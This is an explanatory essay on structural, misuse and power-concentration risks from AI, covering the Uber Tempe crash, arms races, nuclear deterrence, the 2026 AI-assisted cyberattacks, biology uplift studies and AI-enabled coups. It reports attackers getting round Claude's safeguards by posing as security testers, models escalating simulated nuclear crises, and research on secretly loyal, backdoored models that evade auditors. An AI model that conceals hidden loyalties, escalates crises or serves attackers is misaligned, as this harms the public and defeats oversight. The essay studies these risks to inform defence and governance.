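The commentators who blamed the vision system were partly right. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and going 44 mph. At the hardest braking Uber's software allowed, the car could have stopped in under four seconds. But the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classed her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different moments, and whenever the label changed it discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers hadn't provided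 for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human drivers to expect them.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Then, by design, it held off braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. After that second it still didn't brake hard, because its rules allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision altogether.

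Uber had switched off a separate brake that Volvo builds into the car. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, the brake prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the brake was switched off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car had no way to choose between two sets of braking commands.

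The claim of a competitive motive comes from press reports. Business Insider's *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* cites employees and documents for the claim that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for around April. Fortune (2018) reported Uber's early explanation that it wanted to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", which is consistent with either account. Khosrowshahi told his staff that Business Insider was not a place to go for facts, but he also told them "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. The motive is plausible but disputed, and shouldn't be given much weight.

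How Uber staffed the cars is better evidence of structural pressure. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars and doubled the miles a pair of drivers could log, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*. The only person in the car that hit Herzberg was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

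A change in the driver's behaviour probably would have saved Herzberg, but the crash is still consistent with the structural perspective. Uber's infrequent spot checks had already caught 18 other drivers breaking its phone policy, and people who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it. Replacing this driver with a more diligent one would therefore hardly have changed the chance of a crash somewhere in Uber's fleet. Uber reduced that chance by putting a second person back in the car, monitoring the drivers' attention in real time, and retuning the radars so that Volvo's brake could stay on. It solved the radar problem within nine months, once it had a reason to.

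### Cutting corners in a race

Eight days after the crash, the governor of Arizona suspended Uber's tests. Countries have no comparable authority above them to set rules that bind them all, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe think structural pressure is hardest to control between countries.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes what such pressure could do to developers of very advanced AI. Building a powerful system is faster and easier without worrying about safety, so the developers who worry least may finish first. A race leaves less time for safety research, draws money and people away from it, and encourages secrecy. When developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one decides for everybody. The paper cites a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at human-level AI, several of them run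 by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Racing can increase the risk of an accident, but this argument doesn't replace the accident argument. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and racing triples it. Racing then adds 0.2 percentage points. If the careful developer's chance is instead one in a million, racing adds almost no risk of catastrophe, though it still leads to more crashes like the one in Tempe.

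It is also unclear how much of a race there is. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). The American government has loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a country wouldn't do if it thought everything depended on winning. Yet President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and China may feel it has to race if it decides America means it.

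The pressure is easier to see with weapons. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, knew that autonomous weapons could go badly wrong. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and their machines' speed put American forces at a disadvantage. That is a sensible position for one country, but if every country holds it, suspecting one another of going first is enough to lead them all to adopt the weapons.

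Governments have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade. The United States and Russia have both resisted a binding treaty. A non-binding text could still help by defining what counts as an autonomous weapon, but it would do little to reassure a general who thinks the other side is cheating.

### When retaliation is no longer secure

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. A government thinking of attacking has to believe that enough enemy weapons would survive to destroy some of its own cities. This is why nuclear states hide missiles in submarines and move them on mobile launchers.

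Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain how AI could upset this arrangement without anyone meaning it to. AI gets better at collecting and processing data, until one country can closely track submarines and launchers that used to be safe. Its rival starts to fear that a surprise attack could destroy all of them. In a crisis, the rival has a reason to escalate early, while it still has weapons to use, even if it only wants to defend itself. The country with the better sensors can work this out too, which gives it a reason to move earlier still, and the war that follows might be fought without any AI.

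The tracking would have to be extremely good before an attack made sense. If a country had 100 hidden missiles and an attacker could destroy each one with 90 per cent probability, ten would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be about one in 38,000. At 99 per cent, the chance that none survived would still be only 37 per cent. No sane government would risk its cities on those odds. But the government that owns the missiles doesn't know its enemy's odds, and may start to panic well before the enemy has any real prospect of success. The arithmetic assumes that the loss of one missile doesn't make the loss of others more likely. A cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders could disable all of them together.

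In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought it remained to be seen how plausible this was. Seven years later, Rendall and colleagues reported that analysts still disagreed. Some think AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. AI might even make some nuclear weapons harder to destroy. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to launch their own weapons.

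They also give reasons why such fears could be hard to calm. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure how capable an AI system is, so two sides might both go to war expecting to win. A cyberattack may already have disabled one side's defences without that side noticing. Automation also shortens the time for decisions. Several countries have given assurances about keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches, but a weak state that is losing ground might be tempted to automate. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. But AI could also help to monitor arms control agreements, and it may be less prone to some errors of judgement than frightened officials are.

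*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) offers some experimental evidence on that last hope. Leading language models played out simulated nuclear crises, and their moves were ranked on a ladder of escalation. The ladder rose from nuclear signals to the use of tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield), then to threats of a strategic attack, and finally to all-out nuclear war. All the models made nuclear signals. Claude used tactical weapons or went further in 86 per cent of its games and made strategic threats in 64 per cent, but it never started an all-out war. In open-ended scenarios, one of the models reached the tactical threshold only 17 per cent of the time. No model made even a symbolic concession when it was losing.

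All-out war was rare. In two games, GPT-5.2 chose very dangerous moves below the top of the ladder, a final warning at 950 and an expanded nuclear campaign at 725. The game could randomly escalate a move beyond what the player had chosen, and it raised both moves to 1,000, so all-out war began without anyone choosing it.

These percentages come from games and aren't forecasts, and the assurances about human control suggest that governments don't plan to let a language model decide when to launch. But officials in a hurry may well ask one for advice, and a model that never recommends backing down would be a bad adviser in a nuclear crisis.

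### Racing to superintelligence

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually argue that the first country to get it will have a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this for the sake of argument and concludes that the United States should not race. If superintelligence would let one country neutralise everyone else's nuclear weapons, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their survival. They would have good reason to attack its data centres and chip factories before it succeeded, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

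America could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but the case for racing assumes that they do. Hiding the project might also work, but is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win the race themselves, but then America might lose.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive war is very likely. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, nobody knows whether an attack would stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with another nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They are less sure what would happen if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. They also note that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a war is already possible.

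Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma. In the more famous prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma each side would rather that both held back, and races only because it fears that the other will. With some made-up payoffs for one country, it looks like this:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 4 | 0 |
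| **We race** | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds. So a country that is 60 per cent sure its rival will hold back will race, even though it would prefer that nobody did. Inspections that raised its confidence to 70 per cent would lead it to hold back, with no change in its preferences.

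All of this depends on racing alone being worth less than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman think it is, because the racer risks war, loss of control of its own system, and tyranny at home. Someone who thinks the accident argument is weak would worry less about loss of control and might raise the 3 in the table to a 5, which makes racing better whatever the rival does. To bring the value back down, they would need to think the dangers of war and tyranny were serious enough without it.

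Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if military capability leaps ahead very suddenly, because otherwise other countries keep up. Garfinkel doubts this sort of jump. His view that instability is a separate worry seems right for submarines and missile launchers. But anyone who rejects the accident argument because they expect gradual progress should also be sceptical about most of the superintelligence route to war. The remaining risk is that governments believe in the jump and act on that belief.

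### Do the categories hold?

Accident, misuse and structural risks overlap. Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, expect this because they intend structure as a perspective on risks of any kind. Competition may lead engineers to cut corners and cause an accident. Researchers may publish a model to build their reputations, and someone may misuse it. So it doesn't make sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, though one can ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk.

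Sam Clarke later went further, commenting under the post that the concept now seemed to add mostly confusing abstraction. Clarke argued that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often all three, and that people who think about AI risk should just keep that in mind.

The machine-learning researcher Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, complains, by contrast, that people don't talk about structure enough. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. To him, "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, even though developers should have known better, and "misuse" suggests a villain. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but plenty of people will accept some risk to everyone else for a large personal gain.

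Rohin Shah replied that "structural" suggests even more strongly than "accident" that nobody is to blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

Shah's point applies to the Tempe crash. The NTSB blamed the driver, Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight, so "no one at fault" fits the railways of 1914 much better than it fits Uber. But Krueger's conclusion is still right, since Uber could have spent years telling its drivers to be careful without making its fleet much safer. The overlap matters mainly when adding up risks. If an estimate of accident risk already includes developers' haste, adding a separate figure for structural risk counts the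 haste twice.

### Would a war matter in the long run?

Garfinkel takes the danger of instability seriously, but he has two doubts about whether it gives longtermists a good reason to work on AI. First, he doubts that a mid-sized war would have very long-run effects. If someone in England in 1780 had prevented a war, they might have saved thousands of lives, but it would still be hard to say what would be different today as a result. Second, he doubts that working on AI is the best way to prevent war. Someone who wants to prevent a war over Taiwan might do more good through diplomacy.

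For people who care mainly about those alive today, the first doubt isn't a problem. Shulman and Thornley's figure for the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is 5 per cent a century, or about half a per cent a decade. Suppose that AI accounts for a tenth of that risk (nobody has measured it) and that such a war would kill nearly every American. AI then adds 0.05 percentage points to each American's chance of dying in the next decade. At $10 million a life, removing that added risk is worth $1.7 trillion to the country, and removing a hundredth of it is worth $17 billion. The second doubt still applies, because the same money might do more to reduce the other nine-tenths of the risk.

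The longtermist case for preventing a war depends on the war doing permanent damage. A full-scale nuclear war might do that, as might a smaller one that left a single power in control of the world. Harms too small to be permanent on their own might also become so in combination. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes a world without a runaway system, in which many governments and companies share power and change is slow enough for people to follow. In that world, AI still causes cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and easier access to weapons, and each makes the others worse. For example, a cyberattack in the middle of a crisis is more dangerous when nobody trusts the news. Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, which seems right, but that isn't yet a reason to think that preventing any one of these harms would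 have lasting effects.

### What governance and safety work could do

Within one country, structural work can be ordinary regulation. When Herzberg died, Arizona had no process for approving tests of self-driving cars, and the federal government only invited companies to assess their own safety. The NTSB recommended that the federal government make those assessments compulsory and that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test, with a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers in each application. Such rules apply to every company, so none falls behind its competitors by putting a second person in the car.

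Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what an agreement between countries needs: a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the line, technical means to monitor compliance, and a credible way to punish cheating. One of their examples of success is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences and so helped preserve each other's ability to retaliate. The treaty worked for thirty years, until the United States withdrew. An equivalent for AI would have to cover submarine tracking, which is harder to inspect than a missile site. A commitment to keep AI out of launch decisions would be easier to agree on, but not much easier to verify.

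Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying a ban on superintelligence because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That assumption was doubtful in 2024 and looks more so now that the most capable systems come from companies that sell them to the public. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will eventually let people build very capable systems on widely available hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research, which might go ahead even if everything else fails. It would make it more likely that whoever deploys superintelligence first knows how to align it.

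Technical safety work does nothing about the submarine problem directly. A system that tracks submarines is doing what its makers want, and aligning it better would only make it better at tracking them. Safety researchers can help by reducing what people give up to be cautious, as Uber's engineers did when they retuned the radars and could use Volvo's brake alongside their own system. They can develop ways for inspectors to check what a rival is running. They can also find out how models behave before an official asks one for advice in a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) already tests leading models on escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

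Some of this work could backfire. Commanders are wary of autonomous weapons partly because of the danger of accidents, so researchers who make the weapons more reliable may also make them more common. Whether the greater reliability is worth the wider use depends on who else is building the weapons and what limits governments will agree to, and machine-learning researchers are not especially well placed to judge either. For much the same reason, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted the field to include more historians and social scientists, many of whom have spent their careers studying how wars start when nobody wants one.

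## Deliberate misuse: the AI-assisted attacks of 2026

Misuse is easier to explain than an arms race because someone intends the harm. It also doesn't require a misaligned system. A criminal trying to break into a hospital's network wants a model that understands the instruction, follows it exactly and doesn't give up. Most people would call that a well-aligned assistant, but the model's developer wants it to refuse, so the developer's aims conflict with the user's. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 gave people reason to worry about misuse, whatever they thought of the accident argument.

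### What the agencies reported

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were using automated hacking tools built for legitimate security testing. They ran these tools on cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download, or on commercial models bought through illegal resellers. The tools exploited no new weaknesses, but they found existing ones faster and more thoroughly, and they cost little to run.

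Japan has figures on breaches because companies there must report them to the privacy regulator within three to five days of finding them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. September's total was 303, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so the rate rose from about ten a day in September to 52 a day in early October. The total number of people affected since April is 260 million, twice Japan's population, because many people are counted more than once. The count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms.

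The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) followed on 5 December. It describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. An executive order requires American agencies to call AI "super intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI named no culprits and announced no arrests.

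### How much of it was AI?

Nobody knows what share of the attacks used AI. The Japanese regulator counts breaches regardless of cause, and Nippon.com's remark that AI probably helped with many of them is not a measurement.

In early October several Japanese security experts thought there was no proof that the attackers had used AI. The technology site ＠IT interviewed them for *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因”* (2026; "The 'real cause' Japanese companies avoid looking at by blaming AI for cyberattacks"). Toshio Nawa pointed out that reports can rise without a rise in attacks, because investigators may uncover an old breach, and one break-in at a shared supplier can lead several companies to report. Hiroshi Kawaguchi guessed that the attackers had used AI but said he had no evidence.

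On 19 October, a Japanese security company confirmed that attackers had used an AI tool. It also found six more servers set up to attack Japanese firms, and the targets included eight companies that had disclosed breaches in September and October. In November, a wider investigation found about 1,000 servers worldwide that attackers had probably used in the same way, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). AI therefore played a part, and the timing suggests a large one. But eight companies are a small fraction of the 830 reports, so this evidence doesn't justify attributing the whole October surge to AI.

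### Cheaper attacks and cheaper defence

AI lowers the skill, time and money that an attack takes. Suppose that trying to break into a small company takes a specialist a week and costs $5,000. If one attempt in fifty succeeds and brings in $20,000, the average return is $400, so the attack loses money. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $50, the average profit is $350, and the criminal can try thousands of companies at once. The company's security is no worse than before, but it used to be protected because attacking it was unprofitable. Kawaguchi made a similar point about the Japanese victims, saying that their weaknesses had been there for months or years and that they had been lucky.

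Defenders can use the same tools to attack their own networks first and fix the flaws they find. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said the British government was finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*. By November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

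But after a flaw is found, every organisation that uses the software still has to install the update, and The Record quotes a warning from the NCSC's chief technology officer about a coming "patch wave". Attackers can also let an agent try anything because they don't care if something breaks, whereas a hospital can't let one experiment on the systems that run its wards. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* accepts that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can, and an NCSC official expects attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term.

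In the long term, AI may help defenders more than attackers, because developers can search their software for flaws before attackers can. If AI gets good enough at finding these flaws, new software could have far fewer of them than today's. The attacks of 2026 would then be part of a few bad years, which would matter a great deal to the people living through them but give longtermists little reason to work on the problem.

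### From costly to catastrophic

Stolen records and broken websites are expensive, but the victims recover. A cyberattack could do damage on the scale that worries longtermists only if it hit something much harder to restore, such as a country's power supply or its control over nuclear weapons.

Biology is a more plausible route to catastrophe. A virus copies itself, and people can't be immunized as quickly as software can be patched. Vaccine developers had the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020 and worked at record speed, but Britain didn't approve the first fully tested vaccine until December. So if AI helped attackers and defenders equally, the attackers would still have a head start of months.

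Whether researchers find that AI helps non-experts with dangerous biology depends on where they test it. AI does very well on written tests. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) asked practical questions about problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent.

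In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Some could use AI, and the others had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nine in ten participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

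*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind involved in making a virus. Half could use AI models and half had only the internet. AI made no detectable difference to completion of the core tasks, which 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the others managed, though the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

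This trial is the best evidence against the most alarming claims because it tested hands-on work, but it is weaker than it looks. Only four or five people in each group finished, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The models were from mid-2025 and are now well out of date. The participants were also novices, whereas the most worrying person may be someone with a biology degree and some laboratory experience, who has the manual skills and lacks only the knowledge that AI seems best at providing.

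Preventing even a modest effect could be worth a lot. Shulman and Thornley's figure for the risk from engineered pandemics is equivalent to about 0.3 per cent a decade. If we guess, as for nuclear war, that AI accounts for a tenth of that risk, removing 1 per cent of AI's share would be worth about $10 billion to the United States.

### Is this a case for AI safety, or for better locks?

An obvious objection is that the attacks of 2026 call for ordinary security. The NCSC says good practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. Motoki Nishio, another expert who spoke to ＠IT, said criminals had been selling login details for almost all of the Japanese victims shortly before the attacks. A company in that position needs to change its passwords, and alignment research won't help with that.

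This objection is mostly right about the attacks seen so far. Someone with a million dollars to spend on preventing data breaches next year should probably spend it on helping organisations with basic security. But security experts have been recommending the basics for decades, and millions of organisations still haven't adopted them. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so adding safeguards to those models may be much easier than getting millions of organisations to improve their security.

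The attackers' tools are also improving quickly. In April 2026 an AI model became the first to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder tests, and by December two OpenAI models had solved the hardest, Zero Energy, in every completed run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy's network had stronger security, and the testers hadn't planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model had failed every time. The fastest run took just over five hours and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

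Thesis9 also lists reasons for caution. A mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The NCSC says that today's automated attacks are noisy and easy to detect, so the test left out monitoring, one of the defences that currently work best. The result doesn't show that good security has stopped working, but it does make it risky to assume that advice which would have stopped nearly every attack in 2026 will do the same in 2028.

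The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so an ordinary customer would have had a harder time. Those safeguards are only dependable while models this capable stay on their developers' computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, and its developer can't see what they do with it. If open-weight models match the December models a year later, attackers will have the same ability without the safeguards. Defenders will have had a year's warning, which helps if they use it to fix vulnerabilities.

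### What safeguards can do

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. This probably stops many casual attempts at misuse, but it works badly in cyber security, where an honest tester and a criminal ask for the same things. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The group had got round the model's training by posing as security testers, and the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A model that refused all security-testing requests would have been useless to both the group and defenders.

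Anthropic found that campaign by monitoring how people used its model, and it banned the accounts, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded. Monitoring can catch what refusal training misses, because a long series of requests may look suspicious even when each one looks innocent. But it doesn't cover models that run on the attacker's own machines, and it doesn't protect against misuse by the company that does the monitoring or by a government that can give that company orders.

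Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts on sensitive biology from the training data of some small models. The models kept their other abilities, and extensive retraining on the missing subject did not easily restore the knowledge. But they could still use the information if someone included it with a question. The method also suits biology better than hacking, since it is hard to teach a model to write good software without teaching it how software fails.

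Tests for dangerous abilities, like the AI Security Institute's, show governments and developers how much protection a model needs, but they don't stop anyone from misusing it. They are most useful before a developer publishes the model's weights, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

Governments could make such tests a condition of release. They could also require developers to check who their customers are and to give trusted defenders new models some months before everyone else. The illegal resellers show how easily people can get around such rules, and a law in one country doesn't bind developers in another. Strict rules would also keep useful tools from small companies that need them for defence.

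Reporting duties are cheaper and less controversial. We know how fast breaches rose in Japan because companies had to report them. The obvious improvement is to ask companies, once they have investigated, whether the attackers used AI. Governments are now deciding how to respond to AI-assisted attacks without knowing how many there were.

In biology, the most dependable controls may have little to do with AI. Whatever a model tells someone, they still need physical materials, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. But when Wittmann and colleagues (2025, *Science*) used AI to redesign harmful proteins, screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of those most likely to work. A determined buyer may also find a seller who doesn't check. Still, screening works equally well whether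 the buyer used a closed model, an open one or a textbook, which supports Garfinkel's reluctance to tell biologists to switch from pandemic work to AI.

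## Seizing power with obedient AI

Unlike a criminal with a good hacking tool, anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed help. Soldiers have to turn up, officials have to carry out orders, and workers have to keep the ports and power stations running, and any of them can refuse. After one military coup in Ghana, so much of society disliked how the country was being run that the soldiers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government.

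Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think AI could remove this check. They wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) at Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy, and Davidson explained the reasoning at length in an interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025). They describe misuse by people at the top, which monitoring customers does not stop.

Garfinkel had no good account of what anyone could do now to lastingly prevent the decline of democracy, and *AI-Enabled Coups* is an attempt to give one.

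### Why rulers need people

Davidson bases his account of military coups on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight their own army, so in a crisis most of them try to join whichever side they expect to win. A plotter's main task is to persuade each unit that the others have already joined the coup, which is why plotters capture radio stations. Another method is to call the senior officers together, announce that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and see whether anyone objects. A tenth of an army can win this way even if the rest would prefer the old government.

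So the check is less solid than it sounds, though military coups are very rare in mature democracies. Davidson worries more about executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the judges, legislators and officials who can say no. This happened in Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades. But even such a leader has to hold a coalition together, and can't give orders that too many supporters would find disgusting. In the United States, soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect one another to be, so they would probably refuse to help a president overthrow it.

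AI systems that could do these people's jobs would free a leader from most of these limits. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is about 12 per cent. If 20 copies of one AI model do the jobs instead, they will probably all decide the same way, so the chance is closer to 90 per cent.

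Relying on copies of one model can also work against the leader. If the developers have trained that model to refuse illegal orders, and the training works, all 20 copies will refuse, whereas no human civil service can be counted on to refuse unanimously. So automation doesn't have to destroy the check on the leader, but it moves the decision to obey or refuse from thousands of people to whoever decides how the model behaves.

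### What a plotter would need

*AI-Enabled Coups* names three things that would make it easier to seize power: AI systems that are loyal to a particular leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest models.

A head of state is well placed to seek openly loyal AI. A president already commands the armed forces and can argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief because drones have never checked whether an order was legal. Davidson thinks this would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he can't be confident that the text forbids it, because the framers didn't anticipate a robot army. The president's opponents couldn't load their own AI onto the robots, because the government would control the hardware. Davidson thinks it would be enough for 10 per cent of the robots to be loyal if the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing in a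 constitutional crisis.

A company executive has no authority over an army, so any loyalty the army's AI had to the company would have to be secret. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. Researchers can already train simple versions into open-weight models, and auditors who can only question the model from outside fail to detect them. The paper also mentions a leading commercial model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

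That is a long way from a coup. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts these loyalties by what triggers them and what they lead the model to do. In the simplest case, a fixed trigger produces a fixed action. In the most complex, the model constantly judges its situation and chooses for itself how to help. A coup would probably need something close to the most complex case, and the model would have to keep it up for years without a mistake.

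Davidson also thinks that plotters inside a company would face serious technical obstacles. If anyone had kept a copy of the model, a test invented five years later could expose the plotters. A general-purpose model probably wouldn't control drones directly, so it would have to help design hundreds of specialised military systems and put a backdoor in each. Reviewers who already worry about Chinese spies would be inspecting those designs. But companies use their models to build the next ones, so a loyalty that went unnoticed in one model might be passed on to later ones.

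Companies have exclusive access to their strongest models by default. A plotter could use such a model for political strategy and persuasion while opponents had only weaker ones. An experiment on a Reddit debating forum surprised Davidson because, as he remembered it, an AI system was about as persuasive as the top 1 per cent of human commenters. Filan understood that the experiment would not be published because it had broken the forum's rules. Davidson expects skill at long-term political planning to come later, since it is much harder to train. He thinks the obvious use of exclusive access is to work out how to get loyal systems into the army. A superintelligent system might be able to skip that step and build new weapons in a secret automated factory, but that assumes much more about what intelligence can do.

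### A coup in plain sight

Davidson's simplest scenario, which involves no secrets and no brilliant AI strategist, begins with rising tension between the United States and China. The American government is hurrying to put AI into its armed forces, and the president announces that the new systems will follow the commander-in-chief's orders, as the armed forces always have. Critics point out that this would allow a president to stage a coup, but the president has devoted supporters and a record of punishing opponents, and wins the argument. At this point it isn't clear that anyone has broken the law.

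The president then starts to ignore the limits on the office. Suppose a court rules against the government, the government carries on regardless, and crowds gather in the capital. The president uses drones to clear the streets. A few years earlier, this would have required soldiers, who might have refused. The drones probably don't kill anyone, because the president still wants to look legitimate. AI systems replace officials who object, and a few people who openly refuse to cooperate go to prison. It becomes obvious that nobody can stop the president, even though tanks never surrounded the legislature.

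Ordinary politics could most easily have stopped this at the beginning, when people were still arguing about the specifications for military software. The case has some of the leverage Garfinkel was looking for, because the decision on those specifications could go either way, ordinary officials and engineers have some influence over it, and it is much harder to reverse once the robots are in service.

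### What could prevent it

The most important countermeasure is to change whom the systems obey. Davidson wants AI to follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power, and he wants military systems to answer to many people instead of one. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a career guide to the problem, adds that developers should test whether the documents that define a model's behaviour would allow it to help with a power grab.

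"Follow the law" is a hard instruction to specify. Filan joked that he was only 90 per cent sure that the US Air Force was constitutional, since the Constitution mentions an army and a navy but not an air force. The United States was also founded by colonies that broke British law. If California declared independence illegally but with wide support, human soldiers would have to decide what to do at the time, whereas an automated army's designers would already have decided, perhaps without noticing. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. He suggested, among other things, that AI systems could predict what Supreme Court judges would decide if they were acting in good faith. He also pointed out that no default is neutral, because a machine that does nothing in a crisis helps whichever side has machines that act.

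The main defence against secret loyalties is to have more than one supplier. One company's model could control a military robot while a second company's model could shut it down, and each could audit the other. If there were a 5 per cent chance that each company had planted a loyalty, and the two had no connection, the chance that both had done so would be one in 400. This defence doesn't work against a president who can give orders to both companies. Inside a company, the people who train a model shouldn't have access to the tests that others will use to check it, because they could train it to pass them.

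To prevent exclusive access to the best AI models, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing them widely when that is safe, and with trusted bodies such as Congress and outside auditors when it isn't. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers and using contracts to stop companies and governments from gaining too much influence over each other. Davidson suggests monitoring how companies and governments use large amounts of computing power, because a plot to seize power would need a lot of it, as would an AI system that had escaped control.

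### The conditions in 2026

One of the three risk factors was already present by the end of 2026. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely, and staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

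A trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, so its few trustees have more say than the shareholders over who the directors are.

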